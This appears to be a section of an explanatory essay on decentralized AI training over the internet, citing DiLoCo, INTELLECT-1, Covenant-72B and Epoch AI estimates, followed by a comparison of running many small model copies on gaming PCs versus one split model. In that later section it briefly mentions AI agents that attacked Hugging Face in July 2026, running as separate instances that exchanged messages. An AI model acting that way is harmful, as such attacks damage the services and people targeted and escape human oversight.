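Training a model moves far more data between computers than running it. Usually, many machines each train a copy of the model on different text. After every step, they share their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take about 8 days for a 671-billion-parameter model over home connections that upload 60 Mbit/s. The 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take 5,000 years.

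Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps, then calculates how the copy has changed. The sites average these changes, use the average to update a shared model, and repeat the process from there. In experiments with eight sites, this worked as well as ordinary training and sent 500 times less data. The method may become less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI estimates, from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre.

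*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run that used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model at sites on three continents. Each site had eight H100 chips and trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time. The sites then exchanged updates, which typically took under 2 minutes when they were all in the United States and nearly 8 minutes when they were spread around the world. The run coped with sites joining and leaving one at a time, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved version of the model.

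The largest such run described here is *Covenant-72B*, by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and at least 70 participants did, with an average of 17 contributing at a time. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each. Each exchange took 70 seconds and followed 20 minutes of training. Since participants might cheat or make mistakes, a validator program checked whether their contributions improved the model's predictions. The table compares the result with two earlier internet runs and a model that Meta trained conventionally. It uses Lidin and colleagues' scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent.

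| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Time spent computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 83 to 96% | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 94.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | – | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B thus roughly matches a model from 2023. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, not a home computer, because each held a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research has instead split models by layers during training, which lets machines with little memory take part, but the examples Epoch AI gives have only about 8 billion parameters.

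Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet. Most of the work is attempting problems, and a machine can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only its written attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a worldwide network that anyone could join.

Google has worked on a version of DiLoCo for its own data centres that does not have to wait for slow or broken machines. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. Dividing them into eight independent groups kept 88 percent of the computing time useful, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that also adapts to failures. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. Epoch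 AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a much larger training run, spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart that together use 10 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expects training on other people's spare machines to be limited more by a shortage of computing power than by bandwidth. As of late 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI doubts. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin, worth about $30 billion, suggests that larger networks are possible, but its owners earn money from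 running it. Epoch AI concludes that internet training can grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

### One mind or many copies

Someone with 63 gaming PCs could run a separate copy of a smaller model on each, such as the 15 GB Qwen 3.8 27B, instead of splitting one large model across them. On a graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second, each copy could generate at most about 70 tokens a second, so the 63 copies together could generate up to about 4,400. The split model would generate half a token a second in one conversation, or a few hundred tokens a second across many conversations. Splitting is worthwhile mainly for work that the smaller model can't do.

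Copies also communicate far less than the parts of a split model, which have to send 378,000 packets one after another to write 6,000 tokens. A whole copy can write the same amount without sending anything, then pass on a 1,000-word summary in a single message of about 6 KB. With so few messages, a delay of 30 milliseconds, or even a minute, hardly matters. This arrangement is close to the "huge number of small and fast thoughts" that Yudkowsky described. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran as separate instances that exchanged messages.

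Running many copies is useful for work that divides into independent parts, such as looking for flaws in a thousand programs or reading a large archive. It also helps with problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. If one copy has a 5 percent chance of finding a proof, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 63 copies working independently will find it. The true figure would be lower because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

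Extra copies help much less with a long argument in which each step depends on the one before, which is the kind of work Rogers had in mind. If no copy can manage a particular step, adding more copies of the same model may not help, but a larger model might. When there is no hurry, a large model that takes a day to work through such a problem could be more useful than thousands of quick attempts by a smaller one. When speed matters, a copy on a single machine would do better, even if it were less capable.
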